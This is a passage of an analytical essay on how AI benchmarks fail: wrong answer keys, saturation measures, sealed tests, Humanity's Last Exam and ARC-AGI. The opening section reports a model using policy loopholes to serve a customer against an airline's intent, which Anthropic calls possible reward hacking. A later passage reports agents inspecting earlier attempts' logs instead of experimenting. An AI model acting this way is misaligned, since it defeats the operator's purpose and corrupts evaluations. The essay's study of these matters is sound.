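On one reading, the model did its job very well. Each step complied with the written policy, and the customer got help that the designers had not thought possible. Anthropic presented it this way in its launch announcement, which is quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, and in a later article on evaluating agents it called the result a better solution for the user.

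The workaround was better for the user, but the model was working for the airline. Airlines sell basic economy tickets cheaply because passengers can't change them, and an agent who offers everyone a way around that restriction in effect abolishes it. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that in other contexts such behaviour could count as reward hacking, or satisfying the wording of a rule or goal in a way that defeats its purpose. When several models were given the dilemma for the LessWrong post, Opus found it difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline.

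When Anthropic reworded the policy to forbid any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This partly supports the kinder interpretation, because the model complied once the airline's intention was clear. But an airline can't list every loophole in advance, just as a test designer can't list every good answer, and it wants its agents to recognise a rule's purpose without being told.

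Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section, which changed the comparison between its own models:

| Model | Original airline section | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original version, but on the corrected version they are ten points apart, and Opus 4.1 has moved slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Every good model loses a point to a wrong number in a mathematics key, but only models that can find a clever workaround lose points to a rubric that penalizes it, so such a rubric can change rankings as well as scores.

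The corrections also covered several other faults in the tasks and grading, so these figures don't show how much the loopholes mattered. Anthropic also wrote the corrections after seeing its own models' results. It submitted them to the benchmark's authors and advises against using the original section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

The original τ-bench, an earlier benchmark with a similar airline section, has comparable problems. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Agents can still pass some of the faulty tasks, since the most accurate agent listed there scores 58.8% and the other 26 tasks alone would give it at most 52%.

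Clarifying the policy makes the rubric fair but removes the most informative part of the test. A company that wants a model to handle its refunds would probably like to know how the model behaves when a rule has a gap. It could learn this from the model's transcripts, but not from a score of 0 or 1.

### Reviewing keys with AI

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that all of these errors were found, and that AI is making such errors much easier to find. OpenAI makes this point about SWE-bench Pro, and an AI-assisted review revealed the extent of FrontierMath's errors, most of which experts had missed for years.

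In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% of them as having major faults, meaning faults that made a task unsolvable as written. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in tests of safety and alignment (42.2%), where grading often depends on complicated rubrics and on language models as judges. When the researchers removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, average scores rose and the models' ranking changed.

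These percentages depend on how accurate the AI reviewer is. Its accuracy could be checked on Terminal-Bench 2, where the maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. In a run with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewer found 14 of them. Of its 24 findings on those tasks, 58% clearly matched a fault on the maintainers' list. Some of the others may be real faults that the maintainers overlooked, since about 73% held up when people checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand. On two scientific benchmarks with known faults, half or fewer of the reviewer's findings clearly matched the list. AI review is therefore useful for deciding which questions people should look at first, but it misses some faults, and a benchmark that deleted every flagged item would lose many good questions.

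This method also misses errors when the reviewing model makes the same mistake as the question's author, because the model won't flag the key. Audits that start from the questions strong models fail, including OpenAI's, have the same weakness. They find wrong keys that lower models' scores but miss those that raise them, so part of the rise in scores after an audit may reflect which errors the auditors looked for. Finding the other errors takes someone who knows the subject better than both the author and the models.

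Few people can check these answers, and sealing a test keeps most of them out. White could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and the LessWrong author could check SWE-bench Pro, because anyone can download them. FrontierMath has only 12 public problems, and OpenAI is the only outsider with access to most of the rest and their solutions. A critic in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that people who can't see the problems can hardly interpret the scores. They also couldn't have noticed that the answers were wrong.

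Errors in a public test can also take a long time to find. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI audited it, despite earlier complaints about individual tasks. But outsiders could at least document those complaints, whereas a mathematician who suspected errors in FrontierMath's keys had almost nothing to examine. Publishing the keys would let many more people correct them, but the keys could then end up in the next model's training data. The makers of a sealed test can avoid part of this trade-off by having outside specialists check a random sample of the items under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing the error rate. A random sample would include questions where the models' answers match the key, so it could also catch mistakes that the models share with the question writers.

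## When a test stops telling systems apart

A sealed test with a flawless answer key can still become useless for comparing the best systems, because they may all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that anyone can reach in practice. That highest score can be well below 100% if some answers in the key are wrong.

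### Stagnation, human level and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top scores are bunched together but still below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark can recover when a new kind of system pulls ahead. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides about the study also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles on which Claude Opus 4.6 eventually scored 94%. While scores are flat, it is often hard to tell whether a benchmark has stagnated or reached its ceiling, which is why OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified.

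A test can still tell systems apart after they have all passed human level. If people average 80% on a large test and three systems score 85%, 90% and 95%, the gaps between the systems are wide enough to rank them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition, partly because many benchmarks don't have reliable ones.

A score near the ceiling also doesn't prove that a system has mastered the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers made from easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four closely related variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but they scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

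The stricter rule turned a spread of two points into one of twelve, using the same questions. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If attempts were independent, a system that is right 98% of the time would get four in a row right 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time would manage it 85% of the time. (Kelly and colleagues picked prompts on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general.)

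Saturation is good news if the test is sound and covers what people care about. Once every leading system reads printed postcodes almost perfectly, a post office can choose between them on price. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself. It becomes a problem when systems still differ in ways that matter but the test can't show it, or when people need a low score to rule out a dangerous ability.

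### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also propose a way to measure saturation from a public leaderboard. Take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

If the gap is small compared with the noise, *R* is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. If the gap is large, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when the index is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9.

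The unusual part is *n*_eff, the effective number of items. One would expect it to be the number of items in the test, *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of *n*. Suppose a test has 500 items, the best system scores 95% and the fifth scores 90%. The formula then treats the 500 items as if there were about 22:

| Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
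| 1 (test size ignored) | 37.1 points | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 22.4 (square root, the default) | 7.8 points | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 500 (every item counted) | 1.7 points | 3.02 | 0.0001 |

With all 500 items, the five-point gap is three standard errors wide, and most statisticians would accept it as real. Using the square root of 500 instead assumes that the items contain less information, and the same gap then puts the test just short of high saturation.

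Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost automatically get very low values. That is a reasonable motive, but no statistical theory implies that 500 items should count as 22. *R* is therefore not a real count of standard errors, and a high index doesn't prove that the top systems are indistinguishable.

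Counting every item would cause a different problem, because the index would usually indicate low saturation even when the top five systems were equally good. Luck alone typically puts the best of five such scores about 1.6 standard errors above the worst, which gives an index of about 0.07. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Its index is 0.92 with the square root but would be 0.14 with the full count. The square root and the cut-off of 0.7 therefore only make sense when used together.

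The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although all the systems answer the same questions. In the example, the best system misses 25 items and the fifth misses 50. If the fifth misses the same 25 items as the best and 25 more, then the best system is right on all 25 items where they differ, which is extremely unlikely to be luck. Leaderboards usually publish only total scores, so the index can't account for which items each system missed.

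Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their index depends on the choices they made in building it. When they used the number of test items instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five bands. When they ignored test size, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed in the same band. When they used the third-best system instead of the fifth, the figures were 0.92 and 48.3%. Most benchmarks that changed band moved to a neighbouring one. I would trust the index to compare how saturated two benchmarks are, but not to count how many are saturated.

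### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them chosen because they appeared repeatedly in the reports of large AI developers. Their main finding was that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

Some of these benchmarks have stagnated rather than saturated by the study's own definition. The index measures only how close together the scores are, and Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score. LiveBench, a collection of regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

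When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the benchmarks' properties together, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula for the saturation index. Scores of 95% and 90% give an index of 0.83 on a test with 100 items and 0.16 on one with 10,000. A larger test can detect smaller differences, so the effect isn't just an artefact, but it is weak evidence of how fast systems catch up with large tests.

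Age has less effect on saturation than one might expect. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age alone was not statistically significant. The selection of benchmarks may have hidden a stronger trend, because Akhtar and colleagues excluded those without recent results, and developers tend to stop running an old test once everyone does well on it.

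They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding test data does not seem to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of those four were saturated, and the private benchmarks would then look no better than the public ones. The study could therefore easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy.

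Akhtar and Reuel state the result more strongly in their slides, where they list private test sets under "myth busting" and say that they have no protective effect once their "distributional characteristics become known". The study did not measure when this happened to any of the four private test sets. Answering the question would require a study of many more private tests, and more now exist. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and 60% of the version it released in October depends on tests with private questions or held-out answers.

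### Why a secret test can still fill up

Secrecy removes gains from having seen the questions, but it does not and should not remove gains from getting better at the task. A pupil who learns to spell will do well on a spelling test even if nobody has leaked it. This is a better reason than those four benchmarks to doubt that secrecy delays saturation for long.

FrontierMath's hardest tier shows how large those gains can be. Its problems are private, and Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no special access to them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached about 88% by June. Epoch AI was correcting the benchmark's answer keys around that time, which may account for some of the rise but surely not most of it.

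Developers can also prepare for a known format, even when the questions are new. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly to limit contamination, yet it had one of the highest indexes in the study. LiveCodeBench, which does the same for programming problems, had an index of 0.77. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, along with larger tests, harder items and rules for when to retire a benchmark. Updates probably help most when the new questions are also harder.

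Sealing probably slows saturation only slightly, because the comparisons of public and private questions described earlier suggest that leading models gain little from memorising particular items. It would slow saturation much more if leaks were the main cause of rising scores.

### The history of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI, though its makers expected models to catch up quickly. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), they wrote at the launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which turned out to be only slightly too early.

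| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | 8% | First results |
| August 2025 | Leader of the official ranking | 25.3% | No tools |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Best score at the time |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No tools |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | With tools |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Outside test; refused 9% of questions |
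| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The first figure comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and the last from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable.

The starting score was low by design. GPT-4o scored only 2.7% because the exam excluded questions that models could answer, according to a University of Sydney article about the exam (2026). The models used for filtering must have missed some of the remaining questions by chance. A different model of equal ability would have scored somewhat higher, so part of the early rise in scores came from the artificially low start.

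Tools also affect scores. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview, the model could search the web, open pages and run code in the second of its two tests. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another model checked all the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer online, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. Mythos Preview scored 7.9 points higher with tools. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by the same amount, it would have scored about 66% without them, and they would explain only a small part of the rise in scores since early 2025.

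Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview partly because it refused some questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 declined 9% of the exam's questions and still set a record in Artificial Analysis's testing. On the company's wider index, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5 refused, so that score reflects both models' answers.

These details can confuse even careful readers. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes the official ranking for leaving out tools and reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the best score. People also mix up scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part.

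Leaks could also have contributed, since anyone can download the 2,500 questions. The organisers kept back a private set of similar questions to check for overfitting. But as of August 2025, the official ranking, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gave no model's results on that set, so outsiders couldn't compare scores on the public and private questions.

It is unclear how far scores can rise above 74.2%. The audit by Zhai and colleagues implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions are faulty. If so, a system that knew everything might not score much above 75% on the original exam, and the best models may already be close to the highest achievable score. That is hard to reconcile with Live Science's report that human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

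Artificial Analysis has switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, so the new version started with about a third of its scale unused, compared with more than nine tenths for the original.

### What replacements cost

However, people keep building harder tests, and they have not yet run out of tasks that models get wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them led Epoch's index of general capability.

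So the reply is right that harder tests are possible. They have to arrive quickly, though. When researchers released GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it as saturated in September 2026, in an interim update that the company felt it couldn't postpone until the next full version. The full version followed less than eight weeks later and removed three more tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of its methods, now lists 14 "legacy" tests, compared with nine in the current index. (Some of the 14 are older versions of tests still in use, and not all of them were saturated.)

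Hard questions are expensive to produce. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each question in the final public set. That excludes reviewers' pay and the time of nearly 1,000 contributors, most of whom were academics or had graduate degrees. They submitted more than 70,000 questions. Models answered about 13,000 of these incorrectly, and reviewers narrowed those to 2,700 public questions and a private set. Later corrections reduced the public set to 2,500.

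The same method needs more submissions each time, because better models answer more of them correctly. About 19% survived testing against the models of 2024. If only 5% had, the organisers would have needed 260,000 submissions to give their reviewers as many questions. A larger share of the survivors would also have had wrong answer keys, for the reason explained earlier.

Test makers can instead pay specialists for a few elaborate tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design and law. They needed 14 specialised data companies to produce 206 tasks. But small tests are worse at telling systems apart. The table gives the gap that would be significant at the usual 95% level between two systems that both score near 50%, if each task counts as simply right or wrong and the systems'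 errors are independent:

| Test | Items | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2.8 points |
| GDPx | 206 | 9.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks for agents) | 70 | 17 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 22 points |

The gaps needed to tell systems apart are probably smaller in practice, because systems tend to fail the same tasks. Still, the last two tests are among those Artificial Analysis uses in its October index, and such a test can stop separating the leading systems while their scores are still far below the maximum. Harder items leave more room at the top of the scale, but having fewer items makes the scale coarser.

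Harder tests may also cover less. Kan and colleagues left out industries such as government and real estate because they want to track frontier models where those models will matter most, and many everyday tasks already don't justify the price of the best model. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it means the test doesn't measure how well models perform in the industries it omits.

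Finally, every replacement interrupts the record of progress, since 68% on HLE-Diamond can't be compared with 8% on the original exam. A common scale like the one Ho and colleagues fitted can restore much of that record. Artificial Analysis launched its own continuous scale alongside the October index. Regulators have a harder time because they can't rewrite a list of approved benchmarks every few weeks. Akhtar and Reuel warn that such lists often can't keep up as benchmarks go out of date, and that the worst case is a saturated test with known faults, because it makes a question about a system's abilities look settled.

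## Why inventiveness is hard to score against a key

Most of the harder replacement tests still consist of questions whose writers already knew the answers. This works well for testing knowledge or accuracy but less well for testing inventiveness, because whoever writes the key has to supply the solution in advance, and inventiveness means producing a good solution, method or idea that nobody has supplied.

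### New to whom

An invention is always new to someone, and a test of inventiveness has to settle who that is. A system can face at least three sorts of novelty:

- A new item of a familiar type. A pupil who has practised long multiplication has probably never seen 4,718 × 392, but knows what to do with it.
- A type of task that is new to the system. Someone hands the same pupil a board game without its rules.
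- A result that is new to everyone, such as a proof of an open conjecture.

Ordinary held-out tests, such as Scale AI's fresh arithmetic problems, mostly contain new items of familiar types.

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a related distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Mastering an unfamiliar type of task can take psychological creativity without producing anything historically creative. Boden considered psychological creativity more fundamental, because every historically creative idea is also new to the person who has it. Historical creativity depends partly on what other people have done. If a proof turns out to have appeared earlier in a forgotten letter, it no longer counts as historically creative, although the thinking behind it was just as good.

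### The dilemma

Test designers can write an answer key only for questions whose answers they already know. A test scored against that key therefore measures whether a system can rediscover those answers.

Rediscovery can still be worth measuring. Suppose someone invents a puzzle, solves it and tells nobody. A system that then solves it has had an idea that was new to the system, so the test measures psychological creativity. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) describes tests like this, in which AI agents investigate simulated worlds to work out their hidden rules. The agents can't have read the rules beforehand, but in early runs where old logs or shared folders were visible, some tried to inspect previous attempts instead of running new experiments.

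Tests like these leave out part of what inventors do. The physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and their program recovered all 100, as the Deccan Herald reported. But they knew that each set of data had a formula behind it, while a physicist with fresh measurements doesn't know that and may have measured the wrong things.

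The other half of the dilemma has an exception, because designers can sometimes write a rule for checking an answer they don't have. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors of a large number by multiplying them, and some benchmarks now consist of open problems whose solutions a program can check in a similar way. The dilemma remains where nobody can write such a rule, which includes much of science, since no program can reliably evaluate a new theory of gravity, for example.

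Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether it is new. In 2023 two American high-school students, Ne'Kiya Jackson and Calcea Johnson, presented a new trigonometric proof of Pythagoras's theorem. A sound proof checker would accept their proof, but it would also accept Euclid's proof copied from a textbook, and both would score 1. To credit the students' originality, someone would have to compare their proof with the hundreds of earlier ones.

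### Hiding a discovery that people have already made

Designers could also hide a known discovery from the system. In the best-known version of this thought experiment, a system gets the physics that Einstein could have read and has to come up with general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity. The designers can use the theory as the key, and the system has to do something close to what Einstein did.

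Telling a current model to ignore the last century doesn't work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting produces convincing period writing. Some models' responses were interrupted by disclaimers that they weren't familiar with something as of 1914. The paper concludes that only training a model from scratch on period text guarantees that it has no later knowledge. Its example is GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Training it on commercial computers might have cost $1,440.

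The guarantee depends on the books being dated correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a check of TypewriterLM, a model trained on text up to 1913, and similar models against 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The check measured how unexpected text about each event was to each model, and whether the model could recall the event when asked. Recalling something from after the cut-off is a sign of a leak. The paper notes that a correct answer about an earlier event can also come from a modern account that slipped into the training text. A current Gemini model chose the events and graded the answers, so the check is biased towards events that Gemini knows. Such a check is a reasonable compromise for studying history, but it is more worrying for a test of discovery, where a single stray paragraph about curved spacetime could give away the answer.

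General relativity also has no clear starting date. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that had much of the mathematics of curved spacetime but the wrong field equations. A model whose training text included the draft would have much less to invent than one whose text stopped in 1911. The question is also hard to word. A request for a theory in which matter curves spacetime contains the main idea, while a request for a better theory of gravity could get many reasonable answers that aren't Einstein's.

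Some researchers disguise discoveries instead of removing them from the training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology and asked models to reconstruct the solutions.

Famous discoveries are hard to disguise, though. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a fairly small language model saw five pairs of rival explanations, three from the history of science and two made up. It had to identify the reinterpretation in each pair, such as Einstein's relativity, which reinterpreted equations that Lorentz already had. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48%, about chance, when the researchers replaced every name. Even then, it got relativity right every time, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable from its algebra.

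Memory may largely explain the drop, but accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the made-up pairs, which the model can't have read about. Meaningful names must have helped it in some other way as well. The averages rest on only five pairs, each repeated twelve times.

These experiments bear on *LLMs can't jump*, by Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind, which uses general relativity as its main case. It argues that language models have mastered finding statistical patterns and are quickly mastering formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing explanations where data are scarce. A fair test would need a model that reasons well and has never read about relativity. The best current models have read about relativity thousands of times, and GPT-1914 is far too weak, so its failure would be weak evidence for Zahavy's claim. It is not yet known whether a model trained only on old text can ever reason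 as well as a modern one.

### Chollet's proposal

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed testing intelligence with tasks that neither the system nor its developer could have prepared for. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program plays superbly because its programmers knew it would have to play chess. According to The Decoder, he later compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

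Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out several terms, his formula amounts to

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the training for that task reveals. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains while learning. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one from three examples and the other from a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defined the terms using the length of the shortest program that produces a solution. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than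 for calculating a number.

The requirement about developers distinguishes the proposal from an ordinary held-out test. If a task is new to the system but its developer anticipated it, the developer may have built in the solution, and the score would then partly measure the developer's intelligence.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released the first version of his own test, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical.

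ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with rules that take several steps. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both.

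The foundation keeps two sets of hidden tasks for each version. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, which carries a small risk of leaks. It uses the fully private set mainly for its contest, in which programs run without internet access.

| Test | Launched | Semi-private and private tasks | Early result | Best listed score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
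| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 100 + 100 puzzles | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 120 + 120 puzzles | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 55 + 55 games | 0.5% (best frontier model) | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-2 contest result comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2 has the best score on all three tests, tied with nine other listed entries at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private set.

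An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few actions a system needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels of a game count for more.

The score of 100% depends on the software around the model. In the foundation's standard setup, a model keeps only its own written notes between moves. A second setup, the provider adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%. The higher figures are arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the adapter's features aren't specific to these games and human players also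 remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* takes the stricter view that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard setup.

### How new the ARC-AGI tasks are

For today's models, an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is probably new but of a familiar type. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The test uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times.

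The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to prepare for. The 25 public games are easier than the hidden ones and have little in common with them. The official leaderboard also excludes software written for the test, because such software can contain its developers' strategies. In the foundation's trials, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

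The contest allows specially built software, which makes its scores harder to interpret. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model, with no training on the test games. They test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of action and keep files of the rules they have confirmed or ruled out. They scored 75.56% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Each game was new to the agents, but Frieder knew what sort of game to expect and chose the agents' method accordingly.

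ARC-AGI-3 was probably a new type of task for frontier models when it launched. It is less clear whether it was still new for the models of late 2026, whose developers had months to study the format.

No version of the test requires a result that is new to everyone. The foundation includes a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of ten human testers finish it, so people have already solved every game. The scoring rule also limits the credit for outdoing people. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and a system finishes in two, the system gets credit for being only about 15% more efficient than the baseline. The foundation sensibly wants to keep one odd level from distorting the average, but the cap would limit the credit for a brilliant shortcut just as it would for exploiting a bug in the game.

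GPT-6 Astra used, on average, about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. It developed a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. The notation may have helped it win, but the score doesn't show whether a system devised a notation or simply played well. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended and is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, aimed at tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

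### Asking experts to judge ideas

Experts can judge ideas without a key. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers in language technology each write a proposal on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics. A language model then put all the proposals into the same style, so that the writing wouldn't reveal who had produced them, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

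The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, but they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated for a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested how the ideas worked out in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or AI proposal to carry out. Each participant spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up with higher scores on many of them.

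Random assignment matters because the stronger researchers might otherwise have chosen the human ideas. The 43 projects are enough to show that the AI ideas' scores fell further, but they leave more doubt about which group was better in the end. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for current ones. Repeating the study with a newer model would take another 4,300 hours of skilled work, and that model would probably be out of date by the time the study was finished.

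Even the novelty ratings changed once people had seen the results. A reviewer who calls a proposal novel is partly guessing what it will turn into, and reviewers in the first study expected too much of the AI's proposals.

### Two discoveries in mathematics

AI systems have since produced results that were new to everyone. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form a diamond with five such pairs. Erdős showed that a grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs when *n* is large, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the maximum is *n*^(1+*o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs.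 Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

Suppose a test designer had asked in 2025 whether Erdős's conjecture was true. A designer who trusted Erdős would have written "yes" in the key, and the model that disproved the conjecture would have lost the point.

By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo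 it. Anyone with the formula and the two points can check both facts with a little algebra. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

A program could therefore have graded this discovery, although nobody could have written the answer beforehand. A counterexample is a different sort of invention from the explanatory theories Zahavy has in mind, so it doesn't refute that argument.

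### Whether scores predicted the discoveries

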